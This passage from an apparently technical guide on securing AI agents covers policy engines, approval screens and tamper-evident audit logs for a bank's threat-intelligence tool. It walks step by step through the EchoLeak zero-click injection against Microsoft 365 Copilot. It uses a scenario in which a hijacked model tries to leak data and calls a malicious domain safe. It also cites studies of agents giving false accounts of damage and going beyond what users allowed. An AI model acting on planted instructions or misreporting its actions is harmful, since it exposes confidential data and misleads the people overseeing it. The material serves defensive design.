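It helps to show the model fewer tools. AWS's gateway, the software that all calls to its customers' remote tools pass through, leaves any tool that the current policy would always refuse off the list, so the model never receives its description. A shorter list also makes the model less likely to pick the wrong tool.

### EchoLeak and answers that send data out

A policy engine checks tool calls, but data can also leave through the answer on the analyst's screen. In 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, showed how this could happen in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's email, files and chats. Aim Labs named the vulnerability EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

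The attack began with one email from outside the organisation. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack worked in five steps.

1. The email's instructions read as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Microsoft's injection detector let them through.
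2. The email covered many common office topics, such as staff leave, so that Copilot's search would find it when the victim asked an ordinary question.
3. The instructions told the model to take the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the web address of an image.
4. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.
5. The victim's browser tried to load the image automatically. It would contact only approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that fetched content from other addresses on request. That service passed the data to the attacker.

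The email also told the "recipient" never to mention it, which kept it out of the sources that Copilot listed for its answer.

Copilot had permission to read the user's data and write an answer, and the browser sent the data, so Copilot did not need a function for sending messages. Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that uses the model to reach privileged data, which is another example of Hardy's confused deputy.

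Aim Labs reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025, and Willison (2025) noted in a June post on Ravia's article that the fix was in place. Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers. The GCVE (2025) vulnerability record lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft scored it higher mainly because it counted effects beyond Copilot itself. According to Ravia, customers could not have prevented the attack by changing their settings.

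*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study by Reddy and Gujral, recommends stronger filters, isolating untrusted text from the rest of the prompt, and restricting what an answer can do when displayed. The third measure would have stopped the attack even after the model followed the email's instructions. A list of approved sites is not enough to protect the bank if one of them forwards requests elsewhere. The simplest rule is to load nothing from the network while displaying an answer. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded another flaw that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information from Copilot, so fixing one flaw did not end the problem.

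### Products and official guidance

AWS made its policy engine generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Its rules can refer to the user's login details, the arguments of the call and circumstances such as the time of day. In June, AWS connected the engine to its content filters, Bedrock Guardrails, as Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) reports. These filters are still probabilistic, although the engine follows fixed rules.

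Microsoft's experimental FIDES uses the labels on the data to allow or block a tool call, whereas AWS's rules are better suited to limiting who may use a tool and with what arguments. The bank needs both kinds of rule, so it would either combine the two products or have its own software pass the labels to AWS's engine.

Either product can correctly enforce a badly written rule. In an example from AWS, a shop's policy refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition that limits the refusal to orders above 200 items. The rule is longer and looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. AWS's analysis software converts rules into mathematical formulas and reports that the new version permits more than the old one. It can also find rules that allow everything or contradict each other. It cannot determine whether the shop wanted the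 change, so someone who understands the rule's purpose still has to review it.

AWS offers a trial mode that blocks nothing but records what the engine would have decided. The bank could run its policy this way for a few weeks and look for legitimate calls that the policy would have refused. During the trial, the tool should have read access only.

The engine also checks only the calls that pass through it. If the agent can run its own code on a machine that has network access and stored passwords, it may be able to reach the firewall directly. The bank's systems should therefore accept requests from the gateway and reject any that come directly from the agent. Searches that a model provider runs on its own servers also bypass the bank's engine.

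The joint guidance on agents, which NSA (2026) announced on 30 April 2026 with the Australian Signals Directorate and the other agencies, supports the same basic design. It calls for a central policy decision on each request, credentials that expire when the job ends, and an approved list of tools and versions. It does not prescribe a product or a policy language.

The guidance relies more on other models and on people than AWS does. It suggests that a second agent could check new tasks against policy, and that several agents could jointly approve actions with moderate stakes. But agents that share a model may also share its weaknesses, so one planted text could mislead them all. AWS prefers fixed rules for routine decisions and warns that people tire of approving requests, while the guidance requires a person's approval before any high-impact action. The bank can combine these approaches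 if the engine first refuses any action that approval could not make acceptable, such as blocking a domain listed in a PAP:AMBER report.

A July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds that organisations may need a way to interrupt or halt an agent. A policy engine provides one. Because a "forbid" rule always overrides any rule that permits a call, a single rule forbidding every tool would stop the bank's agent at its next call.

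### A permitted action for a bad reason

The engine can verify that the analyst may block domains, that the tool may do so for this task, and that the labels allow it, but not that the domain is malicious. Suppose a log entry contains a forged note linking the criminal group to a small software supplier, whose domain carries no PAP restriction and is not on the list of essential services. The policy requires that no untrusted text influence the decision, so correct labels would stop the model itself from requesting the block. But the analyst might read the summary, believe it and order the block in a new request, which would satisfy every rule.

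An agent can also choose a harmful way of doing what the user wanted. In August 2026 an AI assistant in Australia changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not reverse. A policy limiting the assistant to its user's own bookings could have prevented the removal, but only if someone had thought of that limit beforehand.

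People misuse permissions too. An analyst who is allowed to search the logs could ask the tool which websites a former partner visits at work. The analyst has the right role, the query only reads internal data, and no data leaves the bank. Requiring a case number for each search would make this harder, but the analyst could supply a real one from an unrelated case.

The bank can limit the damage from decisions like these, for example by making every block expire after 24 hours unless someone renews it. A mistaken block would then end even if everyone forgot about it. But a day without a supplier may still be expensive, and the bank cannot unsend a message, so somebody has to judge the reason for those actions before the call runs.

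## Asking a person to approve an action

A person can make decisions that cannot be reduced to fixed rules, such as whether the evidence against a supplier justifies blocking its domain. But people become less attentive as the number of requests grows, and they can only judge what the screen shows them. The bank therefore has to choose which actions need approval and give the approver facts that did not come from the model.

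### Which actions need approval

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests that low-risk actions should go ahead, risky ones should need approval, and the agent should never take certain others. The bank's policy engine already refuses forbidden actions. An action that it permits may still deserve a person's attention for any of these reasons:

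- **It is hard to undo.** The bank can lift a block but cannot unsend a message. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss.
- **It reaches outsiders.** An email to a supplier leaves the bank's control, and a live lookup can alert an attacker.
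- **It follows contact with untrusted text.** A summary that draws on the blog post may repeat the attacker's claims.

The policy engine would allow the message to the incident channel, but an approval step is reasonable because the message cannot be undone and draws on the blog post. Searches of reports and logs do not need approval.

### Why asking about everything fails

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approve about 93% of permission prompts, based on the company's own usage data. It adds that users pay less attention to each prompt as they see more. The 93% figure is often cited as evidence of approval fatigue.

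The 93% approval rate shows that users rarely refuse, but it does not show that they approve carelessly. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so someone who read every prompt might also approve 93% of them. The company does not report how many of the approved commands were harmful. Claude Code's users are mostly developers, and security analysts may behave differently.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97% and describes an experiment that tests attention more directly. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. One permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they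 had less to lose than a bank analyst. Anthropic also published the result in support of a product that replaces most prompts.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports similar evidence from ordinary work, based on 11,429 reviews by 400 people of AI-written code. As reviewers gained experience, approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that period.

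Extra approval requests can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who became less reliable after 25 requests. When the reviewer received every action, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer received only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan assumed the rate at which the reviewer tired, so the bank cannot use the simulation to work out how many requests a real analyst can handle.

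### When the model describes its own action

Suppose the hidden instruction takes control of the bank's model, which then tries to send the summary to the outside address. If the model also writes the approval request, it can describe the recipient as "the incident team", and the analyst would be approving the action based on a false description.

Auth0's *Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks and How to Fix Them* summarises a similar example from OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance. A finance assistant reads a fraudulent invoice and recommends an urgent payment to the attacker's account. The manager trusts the explanation and approves, so the records show that a person authorised the payment.

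A model's account can also be wrong when there is no attacker. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent reacted to the damage, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account of what happened.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested how much the source of an action's description affects whether it is approved. The study showed 23 attacks to 15 language models acting as approvers. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a card that separate software had built from the actual tool call. In one attack, the agent added a recipient to an email but left that person out of its description. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the description but refused it when the card listed both recipients.

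The card also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those cases, the figure would have been 2%. No people took part, so the test does not show how often a human approver would notice the same differences.

### What the screen should show

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. The bank's software should instead build the screen from its own records and include:

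- the user's original request
- the exact arguments, with any invisible characters made visible
- every recipient, including each member of a channel
- the data's labels, and whether each recipient may read it
- the untrusted sources that the model read
- whether anyone can undo the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half the requests were harmful. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the approver has to know how the agent made the file to spot the problem.

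| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact arguments, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the action's overall effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The benefit of stating the overall effect is uncertain, because the estimate ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of harmful requests, so the bank cannot rely on approval alone.

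A screen can also show too much detail. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in long displays of an agent's steps. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people working with compromised agents and concluded that good warnings interrupt the user and are easy to check.

### The message to the incident channel

Suppose the model that wrote the summary followed the blog post's hidden instruction, so the message describes the domain as safe. The approval screen could look like this.

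```
SEND THIS MESSAGE?                      Cannot be undone

YOUR REQUEST
  Summarise what we have on the group, check the domain,
  block it if malicious, post to the incident channel.

TO        Incident channel, 3 members:
          you, responder 1, responder 2
LABELS    TLP:AMBER+STRICT   PAP:AMBER
          All 3 members may read this message

EXACT TEXT
  "pay-update.example is safe. Two of our machines
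  contacted it this week. No action needed."

UNTRUSTED SOURCES READ
  Blog post: public web page, contains hidden text
  Internal logs: some fields written by outsiders

INDEPENDENT CHECK
  Offline reputation database: pay-update.example
  is listed as MALICIOUS

[+] The tool's own explanation (may be false)

      [ Refuse ]        [ Send exactly this ]
```

The model wrote only the message text and the explanation, which stays closed until the analyst opens it. The software filled in everything else. The analyst can see that the database contradicts the message and that the model read a page containing hidden text.

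Approval should cover only the action shown on the screen. Kodathala and colleagues compare this with European payment rules, under which a customer's authentication code is valid only for the amount and payee shown. If the model changes a message after a person has approved it, or someone joins the channel where it will be sent, the bank's software should cancel the approval and ask again.

### Asking only when an action would break a rule

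The November 2026 paper *Flowsh* describes a way to reduce approval requests from agents that use a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Such commands are hard to judge in advance because a short one can start other programs and change files it does not name. Flowsh lets the command run, watches what it does, and asks the user only if the result would break an information-flow rule.

1. **Isolate the command.** Flowsh runs it in a sandbox, a closed environment that can reach files and the network only through channels that Flowsh monitors.
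2. **Record what it reads.** One monitor notes every file the command opens, and another notes every site it contacts. Flowsh combines the labels of all these inputs.
3. **Hold back file changes.** The command writes to a temporary layer, leaving the real files untouched. When it finishes, Flowsh applies the changes if the rules allow them. Otherwise, the user approves or rejects them all together, because applying only some could leave the files inconsistent.
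4. **Check network requests before they leave.** Flowsh cannot take back data that another server has received, so it blocks any request that breaks a rule. The agent can then ask the user to allow that destination for a later command.

The researchers tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 knowledge tasks, such as answering questions from emails and scheduling a meeting, and on the 89 command-line tasks in the public benchmark Terminal-Bench. They ran each task three times. A simulated approver refused every action that an attack had influenced and approved everything else.

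The table compares Flowsh with three ordinary sandboxes and with basic label tracking, which requires approval for every shell command. The last column comes from a separate test without approvals.

| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Successful attacks without approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 | 51 of 51 |
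| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 | 0 of 39 |
| Basic label tracking | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 | 0 of 40 |

Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than the lax sandbox on the knowledge tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, but its completion rate was 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. In 39 of 45 runs in which the researchers attacked Flowsh with the approver present, the first approval request concerned the attack itself. The approver in those runs had therefore not already worked through a series of harmless requests.

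In the test without approvals, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote once it had read the planted text. Flowsh still blocked every attack, but it completed only 58.8% of knowledge tasks and 61.8% of Terminal-Bench tasks. Many legitimate tasks therefore need someone available to approve an exception.

Flowsh made completed tasks take 17–34% longer and use 17–55% more tokens. It also stops background programs when a command ends, which caused 21 of its 86 failed runs on Terminal-Bench. The simulated approver never made a mistake, so the results show how many decisions Flowsh leaves to people but not how well people would make them.

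### A second model as approver

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to review actions that could do harm. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, this model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline in long sessions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that approves or blocks an agent's actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so neither the agent's arguments nor text planted in a document can influence it directly. An earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger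 but wrongly concluded that the user had given permission.

At the bank, an approver with this design would probably allow the false message, because the analyst did ask for a message to the incident channel. The approver would need to see the reputation database's entry to notice the error. Giving it the blog post as well would expose it to the hidden instruction.

A model that reviews actions adds little delay in an urgent incident and is available at night, but Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Blocking a domain across the bank's network can be as disruptive as one of these changes.

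### Two-person approval

The bank could require two people to approve an action independently. Suppose each performs as well as the volunteers who used the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study. The chance that both approve would be:

- **Harmful request:** 0.242² ≈ 6%
- **Harmless request:** 0.858² ≈ 74%

If two people had to approve an action, far fewer harmful actions would get through, but the bank would also refuse about a quarter of legitimate ones. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because both people see the same evidence and may make the same mistake. The software should at least hide the first person's answer until the second has decided.

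In an emergency, finding the second person causes the longer delay. Reading the screen may take half a minute, but waking a colleague at 3 a.m. could take 20 minutes, during which malware might keep sending data to the attacker. The second approver also has to be one of the two responders, because only they and the analyst may read the summary.

When the labels allow a block, the bank could let one analyst approve it for an hour while the software looks for a second person to confirm it. An email to an outside organisation should wait for both people to approve it, even at night, because nobody can unsend it. If nobody answers a request in time, the software should refuse the action and call the responder on duty.

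## Recording actions for audit

An audit log is a record that software writes while the AI tool works, so that someone can later find out what happened. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) describes a customer support agent that might follow an outdated policy, call a tool with wider permissions than its user has, or skip an approval. If the logs don't record which document the agent read or whose permissions applied, nobody can work out which of these errors occurred.

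For each step of a request, the log should answer six questions:

- Who asked, and which versions of the tool and model did the work?
- What did the software retrieve, and under which right?
- What did the model propose, with which exact arguments?
- Which rule allowed or refused the call?
- Who approved it, and what did their screen show?
- What happened in the end?

Sure's minimum record of a search contains the query, the identity of the user or agent, the access decision and its reason, and the identifier and version of each source. The bank's search filters by permission first, so it produces no list of matches that the analyst may not see. The log can instead record the analyst's groups, without revealing that the TLP:RED note exists.

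### The record of one refused call

Suppose the model follows the blog post's hidden instruction and requests a message to the outside address. The log entry could look like this.

| Field | Entry | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 5, at 10:04:31 | Log service |
| User | The analyst, role "threat analyst" | Login system |
| Request | Case 2210, naming the incident channel as recipient | Software that accepted the request |
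| Agent | Tool version 3.2 and the exact model version | Tool's credential and model provider |
| Sources in context | Blog post, industry report (version 2), log query 4 | Retrieval software |
| Right to read them | Public page; the analyst's groups | Access control lists |
| Proposed call | `send_message` | Model |
| Recipient | `intake@drop.example` | Model |
| Message text | Hash, and a reference to an encrypted copy | Model's text, stored by the log service |
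| Labels | Untrusted; TLP:AMBER+STRICT; three permitted readers | Software that tracks labels |
| Decision | Refuse, under policy version 14 | Policy engine |
| Reason | No ALLOW rule matched: the analyst did not name the recipient, who may not read the text | Policy engine |
| Approver | None, because the engine refused first | Approval software |
| Outcome | Not sent | Software that runs the tools |
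| Hashes | The previous entry's and this entry's | Log service |

The model supplied only the tool's name, the recipient and the message.

### Why refusals and policy versions matter

A log of only completed calls would show a search, a lookup and a log query, as in an ordinary investigation. It would omit the refused message, which is the clearest sign that the blog post had influenced the model. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that checks tool calls against a policy, records every attempted call with the decision and the outcome.

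Software can unintentionally leave refusals out of its records. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the software refused the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the records had gaps of this kind, including some caused by invalid arguments, but still looked complete.

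Rules change, so an investigator who judges Monday's message by Tuesday's policy may report a violation that never happened or miss a real one. The bank should therefore keep the full text of every policy version, as well as its number.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies this to general statements such as "a person approves every external email". Before anyone can check that statement, the organisation has to specify the policy version, the period, the records that would show whether it is true, and who writes them. If the approval records are complete, one email without a valid approval disproves the claim. To support it, an auditor has to match every email sent in the period to an approval.

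### Why the model's explanation is not proof

The model might generate an explanation for the refused call, such as that it was updating the incident team. That explanation is also generated text, from a context that contains the hidden instruction, so it does not establish what caused the call. The bank can keep it as a lead, in a field labelled as model-generated.

Readers tend to give an agent's own account of its work too much weight. Dai and colleagues gave three models the records of coding agents' work and asked them to mark which of their evidence rested on more than the agent's own words. The models overstated that share by 18 to 55 percentage points. In another test, the researchers had the software insert into 14 records a sentence that the agent's model had never produced. One of the models reading the records flagged all 14 when asked whether the record was faithful, but when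 asked only what had happened, it repeated the false sentence as the agent's own report every time.

Rerunning the step gives better evidence of cause. The bank could restore the context from the log, disconnect the tools, and run the model 20 times with the blog post and 20 times without it. If the model requested the outside message in most of the runs with the post and in none of the runs without it, the post very probably caused the call. The test requires the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn by then.

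### Hash chains

Someone who gains access to the log could edit an entry or delete it. A hash chain makes many such changes detectable by calculating each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. The chain starts from an agreed value, h₀.

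A toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry, and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 0, the entries 12, 45, 30 and 8 give the hashes 12, 29, 33 and 39. The table shows what happens when someone tampers with the entries.

| Change to the log | Stored hashes | Result of recalculating |
|---|---|---|
| Change the second entry from 45 to 44 | 12, 29, 33, 39 | Second hash should be 28, so the check fails |
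| Also correct the second hash | 12, 28, 33, 39 | Third hash should be 26, so the check fails |
| Also correct every later hash | 12, 28, 26, 90 | Everything matches |
| Delete only the last entry | 12, 29, 33 | Everything matches |

A checker who has only the log cannot detect the last two changes. A separately stored copy of the final hash, 39, would expose both, because the altered logs end in 90 and 33. With the toy function, an attacker could choose a false last entry that makes the final hash 39 again, but this is not feasible with SHA-256.

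*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that lets operators save its latest hash in a file that nobody can overwrite or in a public append-only log. A saved hash protects only the entries made before it. If the bank saves one each hour, someone could still remove up to an hour of recent entries, so saving one every few minutes and after each refusal would be safer.

The copy also has to be outside the control of whoever runs the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the same operator runs both the log and its protection, others still have to trust that operator. It proposes recording hashes on a blockchain while keeping the sensitive records private. The bank could get much of the same benefit by sending the hashes to its external auditor.

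### False entries with valid hashes

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai and colleagues made a coding agent's software omit the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

They then kept a second record outside the agent's software, at the points where it exchanged messages with the model and ran commands. Comparing the two records showed what the software had left out or added. On one set of runs, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

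The bank already has some independent records. Its mail gateway logs each email that leaves, and its firewall logs each new block. Zhao gives an example in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The bank can rule out the last possibility by giving the tool an account that nobody else uses.

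### The log as a confidential document

If the log stores the full context of every step, a ten-step investigation could leave about ten copies of the industry report. Those copies need the same protection as the original. If another company hosts the log for the bank, it would receive the copies too, so the bank would need the source's permission to share them.

An entry's text should carry the labels of the material it contains. For the refused message, only the analyst and the two responders may read the text. TLP:AMBER+STRICT would let the bank give access to an internal auditor who needs the text for a particular investigation, but it does not justify opening the whole log to every auditor. The other fields can also be sensitive, since a domain name and a case number may reveal whom the bank is investigating. The bank should also record who reads the log.

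It can store less text by using hashes and references.

| What the log stores | Benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Shows exactly what the model received | Creates another confidential copy |
| Reference to a document and version | Sends the investigator to the source, which checks their rights | Fails if the source deletes or overwrites that version |
| Hash | Shows whether a copy is exact | Cannot restore the text |

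The bank should keep a full copy of the public blog post, because its author could remove the hidden instruction after the attack. The confidential industry report is already in the bank's document store, so a reference and a hash are enough as long as the store keeps old versions. Short values such as domain names need a keyed hash, which includes a secret value, because someone could identify them from a plain hash by hashing likely guesses.

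Retention limits require old confidential text to be deleted, but deleting records from a hash-chained audit log breaks the chain. The aiAuthZ system keeps confidential text in encrypted fields and calculates the chain from the decisions and from hashes of the content. After the retention period, it clears the encrypted fields but keeps the rows, and the chain still passes its check. The hashes also remain, so short messages need keyed hashes to prevent someone from recovering the text by hashing guesses.

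The log can also pass on an attack. If the bank asks another AI tool to summarise the week's refusals, that tool may read the blog post's hidden instruction in the stored copy. Text planted in a log could then change the tool's verdict, as in Pandey and Bhujang's study. The bank should label outside text as untrusted in the log too, and should not let a model that reads it send messages or close cases.

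### Reconstructing the attempted disclosure

An investigator who opens case 2210 the next day would find these entries.

| Entry | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:03:50 | The software accepts the analyst's request |
| 2 | 10:03:58 | `search_reports` returns the blog post and industry report |
| 3 | 10:04:09 | `lookup_domain` finds the domain listed as malicious in the offline database |
| 4 | 10:04:20 | `query_logs` finds two bank machines that contacted the domain |
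| 5 | 10:04:31 | The engine refuses a message to `intake@drop.example` |
| 6 | 10:04:44 | The model proposes telling the incident channel that the domain is safe |
| 7 | 10:05:20 | The analyst refuses that message |

The investigator searches the stored sources for the outside address and finds it only in the blog post. The address is not in the analyst's request, so the model almost certainly got it from the post. The encrypted copy of the refused message shows what the recipient would have learned, including the domain from the industry report.

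The mail gateway has no record of a delivery to that address, which confirms that the refusal worked. Data could still have leaked through a path that neither record covers, such as an external image loaded on the analyst's screen.

The next step is to search the log for other times the same blog post entered the context. Another analyst may have received a summary that described the domain as safe, with no suspicious tool call to draw attention to it. Someone needs to recheck those summaries and the two machines in entry 4.

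### Alarms from the log

Software can apply rules to each entry as it arrives. These would suit the bank:

```
ALARM if the engine refuses a message because
  a recipient may not read it

ALARM AND PAUSE THE CASE if a message's recipient
  appears in an untrusted source
  but not in the analyst's request

ALARM if the model calls a domain safe
  and the reputation database lists it as malicious

ALARM if the mail gateway or firewall shows an action
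  by the tool that the log does not contain

ALARM if an entry number is missing
  or the hash chain fails its check
```

The first two rules would have raised alarms at entry 5, and the pause would have stopped the case 13 seconds before the model proposed the false message. The third rule would have caught that message if the pause had failed.

Some alarms will be false. The model may get a colleague's address wrong, or the analyst may ask it to write to a researcher whose address appears on a web page. Pausing is reasonable in the second case, because the analyst can confirm the address in a few seconds.

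Some attacks, such as leaking data slowly through domain lookups, can be detected only by connecting several permitted calls, which Microsoft's toolkit does not yet do. A rule applied to the log can connect them, for example by raising an alarm when the tool looks up more than 20 names under one domain in an hour. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also suggests comparing an agent's sequences of calls, arguments and data access with its usual behaviour. This could detect attacks that no rule covers, but the agent's legitimate work during a major incident would also look unusual.

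### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the organisation that uses the system. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that the article does not require hash chains or other cryptographic protection.

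Article 19, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers that are financial institutions subject to EU governance rules must keep the logs with their financial services documentation. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use a high-risk system, according to the appliedAI Institute. A bank that builds a tool for its own use is both a provider and a user.

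The bank's tool would probably not count as high-risk as long as it only investigates outside attackers. Addleshaw Goddard explains that Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and utilities. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems intended only for cybersecurity from that category.

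A change of use could alter whether a tool is high-risk. Annex III also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so a tool that scored the bank's employees as possible insider threats could be high-risk. A police force's tool for judging the reliability of evidence could be too. The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas that do only preparatory work, but not those that profile people. The Commission presented the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and even a final version would not be binding, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes.

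The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but did not change the three articles on logging. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

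### Official guidance and draft standards

Official guidance on agent logs is still mostly in draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working-group draft from September 2026 on managing the identities of AI agents. According to Zhao, it requires tamper-evident audit records and lists seven fields they must contain at minimum. It also states that a confirmation in the agent's own interface does not count as authorisation. The bank's log should therefore take the approver's identity and decision from the approval software, never from the agent.

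*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence wants logs that agents cannot tamper with. The bank can do this by letting the tool's software add entries through the log service but not change or delete them.

Standards that could spell out the AI Act's logging duty are also unfinished. In late September 2026, a European logging standard was awaiting approval and an international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. By 21 October, the only harmonised standard published for high-risk systems covered quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement, but providers cannot yet rely on that presumption for their logs.

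The IETF draft's seven minimum fields would not be enough for the bank. They include the action that the agent requested but not its arguments, such as the recipient, so entry 5 would show that the tool had tried to send a message but not to whom. The security organisation OWASP recommends logging the arguments too.
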